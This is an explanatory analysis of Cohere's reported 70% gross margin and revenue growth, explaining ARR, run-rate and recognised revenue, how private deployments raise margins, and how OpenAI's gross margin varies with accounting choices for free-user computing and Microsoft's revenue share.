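# Cohere's gross margin and growth compared with OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers

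## What Cohere told investors and how the measures are defined

Cohere is a Canadian company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text, and sells them to businesses and governments. Former Google researchers founded it in Toronto in 2019. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Cohere has no chatbot for the general public. Many of its customers work in regulated or sensitive fields; they include the Royal Bank of Canada and Thales Canada, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*.

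Cohere's main products are Command, a family of general-purpose language models, and North, a platform on which a customer's staff build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as looking up records or handling a service request. North connects to the customer's internal documents and office software, and employees set up an agent by describing the job in ordinary language. According to 凤凰网's *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), Cohere openly released the model Command A+ in May 2026, in a version compressed enough to run on two Nvidia H100 chips, and released North 2 on 5 October. Modest hardware needs suit Cohere because much of its business is private deployment, in which a model runs on the customer's own servers or in a cloud environment reserved for that customer.

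Cohere competes for business customers with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are far larger. All three pay for a noticeable amount of computing each time a model answers, a cost that makers of ordinary software mostly avoid. Investors therefore look closely at an AI developer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering what the company sold. Cohere has told its investors that its gross margin is about 70%.

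### The February 2026 memo

The 70% figure comes from a memo that Cohere wrote to investors in February 2026 and that CNBC viewed. Cohere reported roughly $240 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) for 2025, above its target of $200 million, and quarter-over-quarter growth of more than 50% throughout the year. It also said that gross margins averaged around 70% in 2025, up 25 basis points from the year before.

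Cohere credited a "capital-efficient model" that it said set it apart from rivals. Most of its revenue comes from software, and customers can run its models through managed cloud services or on their own hardware, so Cohere avoids heavy spending on infrastructure. It said this left more money for winning customers and for research and development. It also wrote that scaling computing in proportion to customer demand insulates it from "the speculative excesses surrounding the broader AI market". For 2026, it planned to expand further in Europe, build out North and have another year of "rapid growth".

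All public information about the memo comes from CNBC's reporting. Other outlets repeated the figures without seeing the document, and Cohere declined to comment to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit and the Canadian business newsroom The Logic (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate*). The target is better supported than the result. BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* reports that when Cohere raised money in August 2025, a source familiar with its operations confirmed that it had told investors to expect more than $200 million in "annualized revenue" by the end of the year. The memo's result is in ARR, which may well be the same measure in Cohere's usage but need not be.

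Cohere is privately held, and no audited accounts are public. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reported that it was still raising money privately in late October 2026, when it announced that ARR had grown by more than 165% in a year. Coveo, a listed Canadian software company, prepares its quarterly statements under IFRS, the international accounting standards, and labels the measures in its results that fall outside them. Those statements are also unaudited, but readers can see which figures follow a shared standard, which they cannot do for Cohere's three headline figures because none are presented under one.

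### ARR, run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

Annual recurring revenue is a company's own calculation of the yearly value of its subscriptions and contracts in force on a given date. No accounting standard defines it, and companies differ in what they include. Some count a contract from the day the customer signs, and others from the day the service starts. A customer who pays by usage has no fixed yearly value, so the company has to estimate one.

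Run-rate revenue is the money earned in a recent period scaled up to a year, by multiplying a month's revenue by twelve or a quarter's by four. "Annualized revenue" usually means the same thing; Hemmadi explains it as typically monthly sales projected over a year. Recognised revenue is the amount a company records in its accounts for a period under accounting rules. For a subscription, that is normally a twelfth of the yearly price for each month of service delivered, regardless of when the customer pays.

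A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. A company opens in January with no customers. On the first day of every month it signs one new customer to a contract worth $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month, and no customer cancels. By December it has twelve customers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARR on 31 December | 12 contracts × $12,000 | $144,000 |
| Run-rate revenue, from December | $12,000 × 12 | $144,000 |
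| Run-rate revenue, from the last quarter | ($10,000 + $11,000 + $12,000) × 4 | $132,000 |
| Recognised revenue for the year | $1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) | $78,000 |

ARR is almost twice the year's revenue, though both figures are accurate. The January customer paid for twelve months of service and the December customer for one, while ARR includes a full year for each. The gap is entirely due to growth. If all twelve customers had been there from the start, revenue would also have been $144,000. ARR is best read as what next year's revenue would be if no customers joined, left or changed what they paid.

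Run-rate revenue can mislead too, because it treats one-time sales as if they recurred every month. If the company also sells a single training course for $20,000 in December, its revenue for the month rises to $32,000 and its run rate to $384,000, while its ARR stays at $144,000.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of Cohere's 2025 revenue. If ARR grew by exactly 50% each quarter and ended the year at $240 million, it started at about $47 million and passed through $71 million, $107 million and $160 million. Dividing the average of each quarter's opening and closing ARR by four gives an estimate of that quarter's revenue, and the four estimates add up to about $120 million. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, gives a higher starting figure. Sacra's *Cohere* puts ARR at $62 million at the end of 2024, and steady growth from there to $240 million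 would yield about $133 million in revenue. In both cases, recognised revenue would be a little over half of the $240 million ARR.

These are illustrations, and they could be wrong for Cohere because it supplies software that customers install themselves. Under the usual accounting rules, a vendor may book much of the licence fee for such software on delivery instead of month by month. A vendor with many of these contracts can recognise revenue faster than the simple model assumes. How Cohere accounts for its licences is not public.

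The two starting points are also inconsistent. Four quarters of 50% growth would be about a fivefold increase, but the rise from $62 million to $240 million is a little less than fourfold, or about 40% a quarter. Sacra's estimate may be too high, or the memo's growth rate may refer to something other than ARR. CNBC wrote only of "growth", and Hemmadi took it to mean sales.

Some sources present Cohere's ARR of $240 million as revenue. DigitalToday, a Korean technology site, reported that Cohere had surpassed $240 million "in annual revenue", and Sacra lists the number under the heading "Revenue", although its text correctly calls it ARR. If Cohere's 2025 revenue was around $120 million to $133 million, treating ARR as revenue overstates it by 80% or more. It also makes comparisons with companies that have published recognised revenue misleading.

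### Gross margin, and what 25 basis points amount to

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering what a company sold in a period, such as computing, hosting and customer support. Subtracting it from revenue gives gross profit, and gross margin expresses gross profit as a share of revenue:

Gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

A company with a 70% gross margin spends $30 of every $100 in revenue on delivering its product. The remaining $70 has to cover all its other costs, including research, sales staff, administration and, for most AI developers, training new models.

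Revenue in this formula is recognised revenue. On the illustrative revenue of $120 million to $133 million, Cohere's gross profit for 2025 would be about $84 million to $93 million. Multiplying 70% by $240 million, which gives $168 million, does not produce the year's gross profit, because the 70% covers the whole year and the $240 million is a snapshot of its last day.

A rise of 25 basis points is a quarter of a percentage point. If the average for 2025 was exactly 70%, the average for 2024 was 69.75%, and the cost of delivering $100 of sales fell from $30.25 to $30.00. The change is smaller than the rounding in "around 70%". The margin was effectively flat in a year when, by Sacra's estimate, ARR rose by 287%.

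Cohere's flat margin means that its delivery costs grew almost exactly as fast as its revenue. Each additional dollar of sales brought about 30 cents of direct cost, as earlier dollars had. Many software companies' margins rise as they grow, because part of their hosting and support cost is fixed and spreads over more customers. Cohere's reported average shows no such rise, which fits its statement that it scales computing in proportion to demand. The flat margin suggests that Cohere did not grow by accepting thinner margins. It also suggests that a larger Cohere would not have a higher gross margin unless something in its prices or costs changed.

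The word "averaged" is also ambiguous. If quarterly margins were 60%, 65%, 75% and 80%, their simple average would be 70%. But if revenue grew 50% a quarter, the margin on the whole year's revenue would be about 73%, because the later quarters were much bigger. With the same margins in the opposite order, the simple average would still be 70%, but the full-year margin would be about 67% and the company would enter the next year with a 60% margin. CNBC's report does not specify which kind of average Cohere used or what the margin was in the final quarter.

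Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* says gross margins of 70% to 80% are typical for subscription software, and places Cohere in that range. The memo's figure of 70% is at the bottom of that range. Gomez told The Information, a technology news outlet, that Cohere's gross margins are "much closer to traditional software sales" than to those of the bigger AI developers, but he did not give a number.

### What the reported memo leaves out

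The most serious omission is a definition of cost of revenue. Companies have some freedom to decide which expenses count as delivering a product and which count as developing or selling it, and for an AI company those expenses can be large. Cohere's customers often need help installing a model on their own systems and connecting it to their data. Cohere could reasonably count the engineers who do that work under cost of revenue, sales, or research and development. A company with $100 of revenue and $30 of acknowledged delivery costs that spends another $10 on such engineers has a gross margin of 70% if it counts them under sales and 60% if it counts them under cost of revenue, although its total spending and its profit or loss are the same either way.

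Cohere has to make similar choices about how to count the computing used for trials by prospective customers, the cost of adapting a model to one client's needs, and sales through a cloud provider that keeps part of the price. For those sales, a company may count the customer's full payment as revenue and the provider's share as a cost, or count only what it receives as revenue. The second method gives a higher margin on the same sales. A margin of 70% by Cohere's definition could therefore be 60% or 75% by another company's, though this does not suggest that Cohere has flattered its figure.

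Recognised revenue is also missing, so the estimates above had to start from ARR. The operating loss, which is the amount by which all running costs, including research, sales and administration, exceed revenue, is missing too. It seems safe to assume that Cohere is making a loss, because Gomez said in October 2025 that he was aiming for profitability by 2029, as BetaKit reported. The size of the loss is unknown and can't be worked out from gross margin, since a company can keep 70 cents of every dollar of revenue after delivery costs and still spend two dollars on research and sales.

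CNBC's account also omits cash spending, which can differ widely from the operating loss. When a customer pays a year in advance, the company receives the cash immediately but records the revenue over the year. When the company buys servers, it spends the cash immediately but records the cost over several years. How fast a company that relies on investors' money uses up its cash determines how soon it has to raise more.

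A stock market listing would fill most of these gaps, because Cohere would have to publish audited accounts and explain how it classifies its costs. Gomez said in October 2025 that he hoped Cohere would list "soon", but a year later the company had gone back to private investors.

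## How selling software for customers' own hardware raises gross margin

Language models run on expensive chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). When customers run a model on their own hardware, they pay for the chips and the cost stays out of the developer's accounts. The developer's gross margin is therefore higher, even though the model is no cheaper to run. This probably explains much of Cohere's 70% gross margin.

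### A private sale, step by step

Cohere begins a private deployment by telling the customer which GPUs its chosen model needs, how many, and how to connect them. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, the customer then gets a list of containers, which are packages holding the model and the software that runs it, and a licence key to download them. Cohere's *Private deployments*, a sales page, says setup "typically takes less than a day", which presumably covers getting the model running but not connecting it to the customer's records.

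The customer can buy GPUs and servers, or rent them from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft inside a virtual private cloud, a section of the provider's cloud that only the customer uses. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* explains that in both cases the customer manages the machines with guidance from Cohere. Prompts and answers stay on those machines, and Cohere cannot see them.

Cohere's remaining direct cost is mostly staff. It offers solutions architects to tailor the installation, machine-learning engineers to tune the model, and customer success managers to help the customer use it. Cohere doesn't pay for more computing when the customer's staff ask more questions.

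Cohere does not publish its private contracts, but two cloud marketplaces list its software fees separately from the cost of computing. AWS Marketplace's *Command A (H100)* offers Cohere's Command A model at $34.25 an hour for each machine, and Amazon bills separately for the machine. *Cohere Models Now Available on Managed Compute in Azure AI Foundry Models*, a Microsoft post by truptiparkar (2025), gives a fee of $17.125 per GPU per hour on Microsoft's cloud, where the customer again supplies the computing. The two prices match if Command A runs on two GPUs, the minimum Cohere gives for it. At that rate, a customer running the model around the clock would owe about $300,000 a year in software fees, before paying for hardware.

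### Where Cohere pays for the chips

In a hosted service, Cohere runs the model and the customer sends requests over the internet. Cohere's own platform charges by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Metronome, a billing software company that keeps an index of AI prices, lists Command A at $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Cohere has to keep enough GPUs running for busy periods and earns nothing from them when no requests arrive. It also gives away some use through trial keys.

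Cohere has restricted API access to its newest chat models. A paid key allows only 1,000 calls a month to models such as Command A+, the same as a free key, according to Cohere's *Different Types of API Keys and Rate Limits*. A company that wants to use Command A+ in production without hosting it has to use Model Vault.

Model Vault, which Cohere launched in January 2026, falls between a private deployment and a shared hosted service. Cohere provides and runs the GPUs, but reserves them for one customer and charges by the hour. Cohere promised in *Introducing Model Vault* (2026) to take on the "full operational burden" of running the model and to spare customers the risk of idle GPUs.

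The amount of that risk Cohere takes depends on the plan. Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* describes a fixed plan, in which the customer commits to a set number of instances (running copies of a model) and pays for them whether or not it uses them. Under the flexible plan, the customer commits to a minimum, and Cohere adds instances when demand rises and bills for the extra hours. To do this, Cohere has to find GPUs at short notice or keep some in reserve, which bring in no revenue while they sit idle.

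| Delivery option | Who pays for the GPUs | What Cohere charges for |
|---|---|---|
| On-premises | Customer buys them | Software licence and support |
| Virtual private cloud | Customer rents them from a cloud provider | Software licence and support |
| Cloud providers' AI services | Cloud provider or customer | Use of the model, billed through the provider |
| Model Vault | Cohere | Hours of reserved capacity |
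| Cohere's platform | Cohere | Tokens |

Hosting can also earn a high margin. In August 2026 Cohere listed Command A on Model Vault at $40 an hour, hardware included, only $5.75 more than the software fee alone on Amazon's marketplace. If Cohere can rent an Nvidia H100 for $3 an hour, an instance with two would cost it $6 an hour and leave a margin of 85% before support. An instance with eight would cost $24 and leave 40%. Cohere did not list the number of GPUs in an instance, and large customers probably negotiate discounts, so either margin is possible. By December it had switched to charging for each GPU, according to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, and was also hosting open models from other developers, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. It is mainly reselling computing when it hosts those models, so they probably earn less than its own.

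### The same deal booked two ways

To see how gross margin depends on who buys the chips, suppose a customer has $10 million a year to spend on an AI system that needs $5 million of chips and $0.5 million of support. The $5 million is one year's share of the chips' cost, since they last for several years. In the hosted version, the vendor buys the chips and charges the customer $10 million. In the private version, the customer buys the chips and pays the vendor $5 million for a licence.

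| | Hosted | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's revenue | $10 million | $5 million |
| Vendor's spending on chips | $5 million | $0 |
| Vendor's spending on support | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Gross profit | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Gross margin | 45% | 90% |
| Customer's spending on chips | $0 | $5 million |
| Customer's total bill | $10 million | $10 million |

The private vendor's gross margin is twice the hosted vendor's, but both have the same $4.5 million of gross profit to spend on research and other operating costs. If each spends $6 million on research, sales and administration, each loses $1.5 million. That loss is 15% of revenue for the hosted vendor and 30% for the private one, so the private vendor has a worse operating margin despite its higher gross margin.

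The private vendor needs less cash because it never has to buy or reserve chips ahead of demand, and if the customer's project fails, the customer is left with the idle hardware. Cohere made much the same point in its February memo. But the private vendor gives up the profit that a hosted vendor can make by charging more for computing than it pays.

The example assumes that the chips cost the same whoever buys them, which is often untrue. A vendor that hosts many customers on shared machines can run one customer's requests when another has few. A bank with its own servers has to buy enough for its busiest hour and leave some unused at night. But a customer with heavy, steady use can save a lot by owning. Cohere's *The total cost of AI ownership* (2026) cites an analysis by Lenovo, which sells servers. Lenovo estimates that a million tokens cost about $0.11 on owned H100s, $0.89 on a rented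 cloud machine and $2.00 through a leading developer's pay-per-token service. Cohere cautions that these are a vendor's figures and assume high use throughout.

### What the 85% estimate implies

The usual estimate that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments seems to come from a May 2025 Reuters report, *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* (Wang, 2025). Wang wrote that, according to the company, private deployments brought in roughly 85% of its "business", "with margins reaching 80%". Sacra later gave the 85% as a share of revenue, and its profile of Cohere still did so in November 2026. However, "business" could mean revenue, contracts or customers. The figure also predates Model Vault, so it can't be used to infer the mix of sales in 2026.

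Reuters reported a margin that appears to be for private deployments, although the sentence could also refer to the whole company. Wang did not specify gross margin, and "reaching" suggests a high point more than an average.

Taken at face value, the two numbers and the memo's 70% average imply a margin for everything else Cohere sells. The company's average is the private margin times the private share of revenue, plus the other margin times the remaining share:

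70% = (85% × 80%) + (15% × margin on the rest)

Private deployments contribute 68 of the 70 percentage points of gross margin. Cohere's hosted and other sales make up the other 15% of revenue and contribute the remaining two points. This implies a gross margin of about 13% on those sales (2 ÷ 15).

That result is fragile, because any error in the inputs lands on a small slice of revenue. Changing one input at a time gives:

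| Private share of revenue | Private margin | Company average | Implied margin on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | −20% |
| 85% | 75% | 70% | 42% |
| 85% | 82% | 70% | 2% |
| 85% | 80% | 72% | 27% |
| 85% | 80% | 68% | 0% |

The 13% figure is uncertain because the memo gave the company average only as "around 70%", and an error of one point in that average changes the result by almost seven points. If the typical private margin was 75% and 80% was the best case, the rest of the business would have earned 42%. If private deployments earned no more than 70%, there would be no gap. The 13% is therefore best treated as a sign that hosted sales may have earned much less than private ones in 2025. Cohere has not published its margins by type of delivery, whereas Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has.

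Even 80% is below the 90% in the worked example. With the example's margins and Cohere's reported mix, the company's average margin would be about 83%. Cohere's 70% margin suggests that it spends more on support than in the example, earns less on hosting, or both.

### Hardware needs and real efficiency

Cohere also promotes its models as cheap to run, but in a private deployment this hardly affects the developer's gross margin, because the customer pays for the computing. Suppose engineers halve the computing cost of the system in the example, from $5 million to $2.5 million. If prices stay the same, the hosted vendor's margin rises from 45% to 70%. The private vendor's margin stays at 90%, and the saving goes to the customer, whose total bill falls to $7.5 million. The private vendor gains only if it can then charge more for the licence or win more customers.

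When Cohere charges by the GPU, it can lose revenue by making its models run on fewer GPUs. A customer who can run a model on two GPUs instead of four pays half as much in fees unless Cohere raises the rate. Cohere's sales page *Total cost of AI ownership* describes its models as "priced by infrastructure you provision", so private contracts may work similarly.

The hardware needs are modest for models of this size. Command A has 111 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and runs on two A100 or H100 GPUs. Cohere's claim that competing models can need as many as 32 is marketing, and the only rivals it names are GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, and its needs depend on how far the customer compresses it. Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* gives these minimums, with the B200 being Nvidia's newer and larger GPU:

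| Storage per parameter | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8 | 4 |
| 8 bits | 4 | 2 |
| 4 bits | 2 | 1 |

The main constraint is memory. At 16 bits each, 218 billion parameters take up about 436 gigabytes, and an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits each, they take up about 109 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. The true figure is somewhat higher because Cohere compresses only part of the model and keeps the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, at full precision. Cohere reports that the compression causes a negligible loss of quality.

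Command A+ also needs less computation per token than Command A Reasoning, a 2025 model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its parameters are split into groups and only a few groups process each token. About 25 billion parameters are active at a time, whereas Command A Reasoning uses all 111 billion. In *Introducing Command A+* (2026), Cohere claims up to 63% more tokens per second than Command A Reasoning, and a further 47% from 4-bit compression. Cohere measured both gains on a server with eight B200s, far above the minimum hardware, so a customer with two H100s shouldn't expect the same speeds.

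VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeated a company figure of 375 tokens per second for the compressed model under light load. *Command A+*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives an independent measurement of 172 tokens per second through Cohere's own service, less than half the company's figure, though the test conditions probably differed. It also found that Command A+ took 3.5 minutes per task, against a median of 13.5 for open models of similar size, and wrote about half as many tokens. But the model scored only 6 on the firm's index of general ability, against a median of 23 for the same group, and more frequent errors would reduce the value of a low cost per answer.

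A model that needs little hardware can still be expensive to run. Cohere's coding model, North Mini Code, runs on a single H100, but Digital Applied (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis found it generated 75 million tokens in testing, while similar models generated about 25 million.

In private deployments, efficiency mainly helps Cohere win customers. A bank that needs two GPUs can start sooner and with a smaller budget than one that needs sixteen. Efficiency directly raises Cohere's margin only where Cohere pays for the chips, on its platform and in Model Vault. Cohere has released Command A+ under a licence that lets anyone run it for free, which limits how much it can charge for the model alone.

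### What could lower the margin

The most obvious risk is a shift towards hosted sales, which Cohere's own products encourage. North, its agent platform, produces unpredictable bursts of demand, as Cohere acknowledged when it launched Model Vault. Rented capacity suits this demand better than owned servers, which sit idle between bursts. A customer can now keep North on servers without GPUs and run the model entirely in Model Vault.

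Model Vault's effect on Cohere's average gross margin depends on its own margin. If it grew to 20% of revenue while the rest of the business stayed at a 70% margin, a Model Vault margin of 40% would lower the company average to 64%, and a margin of 85% would raise it to 73%. Both margins come from the earlier estimate of GPU costs, so Model Vault could raise or lower the average. Even if the average fell, Cohere might earn the same gross profit or more from a customer who moves from a licence to Model Vault, because that customer brings in more revenue.

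The cost of engineers could affect gross margin more than the cost of hosting. The same support cost takes a larger share of a private vendor's revenue because that revenue doesn't include the chips. In the worked example, an extra $1 million of engineers' time lowers the hosted vendor's margin from 45% to 35% and the private vendor's from 90% to 70%. Agents make high support costs more likely because someone has to connect each one to the customer's own records and software. That work lowers gross margin only if Cohere books it under cost of revenue.

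Agents also use more computing. A single request can set off a chain of model calls, document searches and retries, and in a private deployment the customer runs the system and pays for all of them. The customer may even have to license more GPUs, which would raise Cohere's revenue. Pay-per-token and hourly pricing also passes most of the extra cost on to customers. Cohere's margin would suffer mainly where it had agreed a fixed price for a hosted service, or had promised a certain speed and needed more GPUs than expected to deliver it. Cohere's *North 2*, from October 2026, introduces rate limits, user quotas and company-wide spending caps. Cohere presents them as a way for customers to control their costs, but they would also protect Cohere on any fixed-price hosted contract.

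## OpenAI's gross margin under different definitions

Published figures for OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 range from about 30% to 43%, all well below the 70% that Cohere reported. They differ mainly in how they treat the cost of computing for free use of ChatGPT and the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft.

### The audited accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and a week later Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, obtained the main lines of its audited results. His article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the revenue and cost figures below, from which the gross profit and margin are calculated.

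| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Gross profit | $1.05 billion | $5.57 billion |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that the Financial Times verified the figures through unnamed people familiar with the matter. The figures also agree with an earlier report by The Information, which put cost of revenue at $2.5 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, a margin of 42%.

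Zitron published totals and some payments to investors, but no definition of cost of revenue. Outsiders therefore can't tell which expenses OpenAI counted to get 43%, and Cohere's 70% has the same weakness.

### The 33% margin and Epoch AI's estimate

The Information also reported a lower margin from internal OpenAI documents. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, OpenAI's "adjusted gross margin" fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%. Demand exceeded OpenAI's plans, so it had to buy computing at short notice and at higher prices. OpenAI has not disclosed how it adjusts the figure. On revenue of $13.1 billion, a 33% margin implies costs of about $8.8 billion, $1.3 billion more than the audited cost of revenue.

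Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the margin for the months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, had no accounts for a single model, so they took everything OpenAI sold between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They worked in three steps:

1. OpenAI's revenue first passed $1 billion a month in July and reached about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. With steady exponential growth in between, the period brought in about $6.1 billion.
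2. The 33% margin implies $8.8 billion of inference for the whole year. The period had 47% of the year's revenue, so they assigned it 47% of the inference, or $4.1 billion. They added $0.2 billion for servers, networking and similar costs.
3. Subtracting $4.3 billion from $6.1 billion leaves $1.8 billion, a gross margin of about 30%.

The 33% figure is the main input to this estimate, so the estimate is not separate evidence of a low margin. Without the extra $0.2 billion, the calculation would return 33%. It also assumes that inference took the same share of revenue all year. The half-year figures give some support for this assumption, since cost of revenue was 58% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 57% in the second.

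Sevilla and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%, based on a Monte Carlo analysis that calculates the margin many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. The interval shouldn't be read too literally, because their own earlier estimate lies outside it. In January 2026 they had put inference at $3.2 billion and the margin at 48%, according to cobazpost's *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), a repost of the first version. On 6 March they raised the inference estimate on new information. They also removed the computing for free users from their estimate of marketing costs.

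The revised inference figure covers both free and paying users. It leaves out Microsoft's share of revenue and customer support staff, whom Sevilla and colleagues consider a small cost.

### Computing for free users

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* gives 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers as of February 2026. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report by The Information that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying users, and conclude that free users cost around $4 billion. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) has a lower estimate of about $2.9 billion.

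OpenAI could book the cost of computing for free users under cost of revenue, because it is part of running the product. It could also book it under sales and marketing, because free users pay no subscription fees but some subscribe later. The second choice gives a higher gross margin on the same spending.

OpenAI probably records at least some of the computing outside cost of revenue. If it spent more than $8 billion on inference, cost of revenue can't include all of it, because that line was $7.5 billion. Some may be in sales and marketing, which grew fivefold in 2025 while revenue grew three and a half times. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $300 million on marketing in 2024, but one of its later articles implied around $1 billion, close to the audited $1.11 billion. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that only the higher figure includes computing for free users.

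The payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing in 2025, are harder to reconcile with this. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates from Zitron's figures that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue but only 9% ($527 million) of its sales and marketing spending. If OpenAI booked $4 billion of computing for free users under sales and marketing, it must have bought about $3.5 billion of that computing from other suppliers.

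Moving these amounts into cost of revenue shows how much depends on the answer:

| Costs subtracted from 2025 revenue | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Audited cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| The same, plus Microsoft's sales and marketing charge | $8.0 billion | 39% |
| The same, plus PitchBook's estimate for free users | $10.4 billion | 20% |
| The same, plus $4 billion for free users | $11.5 billion | 12% |

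OpenAI's gross margin would be 39% if Microsoft's charge was entirely for free users' computing and OpenAI booked no other computing for free users under sales and marketing. It would be 12% if none of the $4 billion was already in cost of revenue, and 27% if half of it was.

Obsolete argues that the audited figures refute Zitron's long-standing claim that AI companies lose money serving even their paying customers. Every margin in the table is positive, which supports Obsolete on that point. Obsolete also says the accounts prove that ChatGPT earns far more than it costs to serve, even counting free users. That would be hard to defend if the margin were 12%. One reader objected that the argument ignores sales and marketing expenses, which may include the cost of serving free users.

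Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, based on an earlier leak, reported that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in the first nine months of 2025. But the Microsoft charges that OpenAI recorded under cost of revenue and sales and marketing came to only $6.6 billion for the full year. If both sets of documents are accurate and use the same accounting, OpenAI booked at least $2.1 billion of the inference spending elsewhere, most likely under research and development.

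That could be legitimate, since researchers also run models, for example to test them or generate training data. But if all the Azure inference was for ChatGPT and other products, and fourth-quarter spending only matched the third quarter's, inference would have cost $12.3 billion for the year. OpenAI would have kept about 6% of its revenue before paying Microsoft its share. Nothing published so far shows how much of the inference served users.

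### Microsoft's share of revenue

OpenAI reportedly owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue under a 2019 deal. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that such payments would normally count as cost of revenue under accounting rules, but they exclude the payments because these divide the proceeds between two companies and have little to do with what it costs to run a model. Excluding them makes sense when judging whether AI models are profitable in general, but they matter as much as any other cost when judging how much money OpenAI has left to spend on research.

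Counting a payment of 20% of revenue as a cost of revenue lowers gross margin by 20 percentage points. If OpenAI's audited cost of revenue includes Microsoft's full 20% share, its margin before paying Microsoft was about 63%. If OpenAI books the share elsewhere, including it would cut the margin from 43% to 23%.

The amount OpenAI pays Microsoft is also in doubt. Twenty percent of 2025 revenue would be $2.6 billion, but Zitron found payments of only $455 million for the first half of the year, about half of a 20% share of the revenue reported for that period. Microsoft also pays OpenAI a share of some of its own sales, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, so Zitron's figure could be a net amount. That doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, which is about $400 million for the first half alone, because Microsoft paid OpenAI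 only $303 million in all of 2025, by the audited figures.

Microsoft's revenue share may help explain why the audited margin rose by about 14 points in 2025 while the adjusted margin fell by seven. The 40% adjusted margin for 2024 implies costs of about $2.2 billion, some $0.4 billion less than the audited cost of revenue. Microsoft's share that year was $494 million, according to Zitron's earlier documents. The adjusted margin may therefore leave out Microsoft's share, which the audited margin includes, and count the cost of computing for free users, much of which the audited margin leaves out. If so, the rising cost of free use in 2025 would have lowered only the adjusted margin.

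On that reading, a 2025 margin that counted both costs would be lower than either reported figure. If the payments to Microsoft continued at their third-quarter level, they were about 10% of the year's revenue, and the margin would be about 23%. If OpenAI owed the full 20%, the margin would be 13%. This reconstruction roughly fits the leaked numbers, but OpenAI has not confirmed any part of it.

Microsoft's share of revenue will reduce OpenAI's gross margin less in later years. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to cap total payments at $38 billion through 2030, about $97 billion less than OpenAI would otherwise have expected to pay, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. OpenAI would use up almost half of the cap in 2026 and 2027 if it paid 20% of the revenue it projected for those years. Once it reaches the cap, any margin that counts these payments will jump, even if models cost as much to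 run as before.

### Margins reported in 2026

OpenAI's gross margin rose from 33% to 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, which cites The Information's report on documents OpenAI shared with shareholders. The 33% could be the margin for the first quarter of 2025 or the adjusted margin for the full year, so the 39% may be adjusted too. Comparing it with the audited 43% therefore doesn't show that the margin fell.

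Early in 2026, OpenAI forecast a much bigger improvement, with margins of 52% to 67% in the coming years. It had earlier aimed for 70% by 2029. Sacra puts OpenAI's projected inference cost for 2026 at $14.1 billion, which would leave a 53% margin on the $30 billion of revenue OpenAI then expected. After a first quarter at 39%, OpenAI would have to average about 56% over the other three quarters to meet that plan.

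Reports on the next two quarters are less useful here. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, gives an adjusted operating margin, which improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third. That margin could have improved because OpenAI's models became cheaper to run, or only because revenue grew faster than research spending.

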